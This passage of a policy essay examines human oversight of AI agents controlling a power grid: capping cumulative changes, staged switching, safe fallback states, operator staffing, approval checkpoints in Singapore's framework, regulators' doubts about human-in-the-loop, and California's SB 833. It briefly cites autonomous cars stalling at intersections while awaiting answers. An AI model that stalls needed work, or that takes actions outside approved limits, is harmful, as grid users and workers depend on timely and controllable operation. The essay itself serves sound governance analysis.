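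On a grid, a series of small permitted actions can add up to a large change. The permitted range should therefore limit the total change and the resulting state of the grid, as well as the size of each action. It also needs an expiry date, because limits that suit a mild spring may be wrong during a winter storm.

For larger changes, the AI could shift 80 megawatts in four equal steps and compare the measured flows with its predictions after each one. If it had a breaker's position wrong, the first step would often produce an unexpected flow, and the sequence would stop after a quarter of the change. This could catch an error that a simulation would miss if it used the same wrong position. Staging doesn't help when the first step causes the harm, as it would on line 7.

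#### Safe states and manual operation

IMDA suggests refusing an AI's action by default when the approval system fails, for example when no supervisor can be reached. This makes sense for a payment, which can usually wait. On a grid, however, an overloaded line stays overloaded if the action to relieve it is refused. Similarly, some of Waymo's cars stayed stopped at intersections during the San Francisco power cut because they were waiting for an answer.

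A grid company has to define a better default. The AI could stop issuing commands, hand control back to conventional automation and leave the grid in a configuration that can survive the loss of any one line. That configuration may become unsafe as demand changes, so operators still have to take over fairly soon.

Operators can take over from the AI only if enough of them are on duty. If each switching action takes eight minutes to plan, the control room needs four operators, twice as many as it needs to review the AI's proposals. With only two, managers must decide in advance which work can wait. Under the NRC's fire guidance, plants should prepare in a similar way. The people a plant counts on for manual actions should have no conflicting duties, and a crew should demonstrate the action under conditions as realistic as possible. If the demonstration fails, the plant can change the action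 or use other protection, such as fire barriers.

### The dispute over approval rules

Supporters of prior approval argue that it makes a named person accountable for each action and draws on local knowledge. Engineers can build safeguards only for hazards they foresee, but an operator who spoke to a line crew that morning may know something that no database contains. The child-welfare screeners who overrode faulty risk scores also had information that the scores did not reflect.

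Some financial regulators doubt that approval can be the main safeguard. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In a speech that June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England called it "unlikely to be realistic" to depend on a person to check everything AI agents do, as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Members of the Bank's AI advisory group had said in February that keeping a human in the loop might become increasingly strained as firms adopt more autonomous AI (Bank of England, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*).

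These are judgements about what is practical and don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Finance also differs from a power grid, because a bank can often compensate a customer for a bad trade, and trading can be halted, but no payment can compensate a line worker killed by a grid error. Breeden objected to relying on a person for *all* actions, which leaves room for human approval of some.

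Singapore's framework takes that middle course. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's January announcement, says that organisations should define "significant checkpoints" for human approval. The version of the framework that IMDA published in May gives high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour as examples, and says that continuous oversight of everything is impractical at scale. One case study describes a coding tool from the Chinese company Tencent that can read files freely but needs approval to change them. The framework also recommends auditing how often and how quickly people override the AI, and favours fixed technical limits over written instructions to the model.

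Companies should consider the time available as well as the stakes when choosing where to put checkpoints. In the control room, a checkpoint would fit the proposal to energise line 7, because energising it is dangerous, irreversible and rarely urgent. Relieving an overloaded line also has high stakes, but a checkpoint fits it less well because delay is dangerous.

It is also hard to decide what counts as high stakes. Relins and Birks point out that the stakes depend on how an organisation later uses an output. Marking a line repair as finished in the maintenance schedule looks like clerical work, and a company might well let an AI do it without approval. The next day, another system could use that entry to propose energising the line.

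California's SB 833 would have waived human approval where it was "substantially disruptive", leaving only real-time monitoring and periodic review. Someone watching a fast system may have no time to intervene, and periodic review comes after the damage. The bill did not require an interlock or other automatic safeguard to replace approval. Agencies could still have installed one, and existing relays would have kept working, so the exception would not necessarily have left a system unprotected.

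"Disruptive" was also the wrong test, because an agency with too few reviewers could find approval disruptive even for slow, dangerous actions that a person ought to check. Nuclear regulation puts more of the burden on whoever wants to change the protection. In the NRC's review plan, replacing an automatic action with a manual one is an example of a change that calls for a human-factors review.

A stricter exception could draw on that approach. An agency would have to show through timed trials that people cannot approve the action before delay becomes dangerous. It would also have to show that a safeguard independent of the AI prevents the worst outcome of a wrong action. If it could show only the first, the AI should not be allowed to take that action at all.
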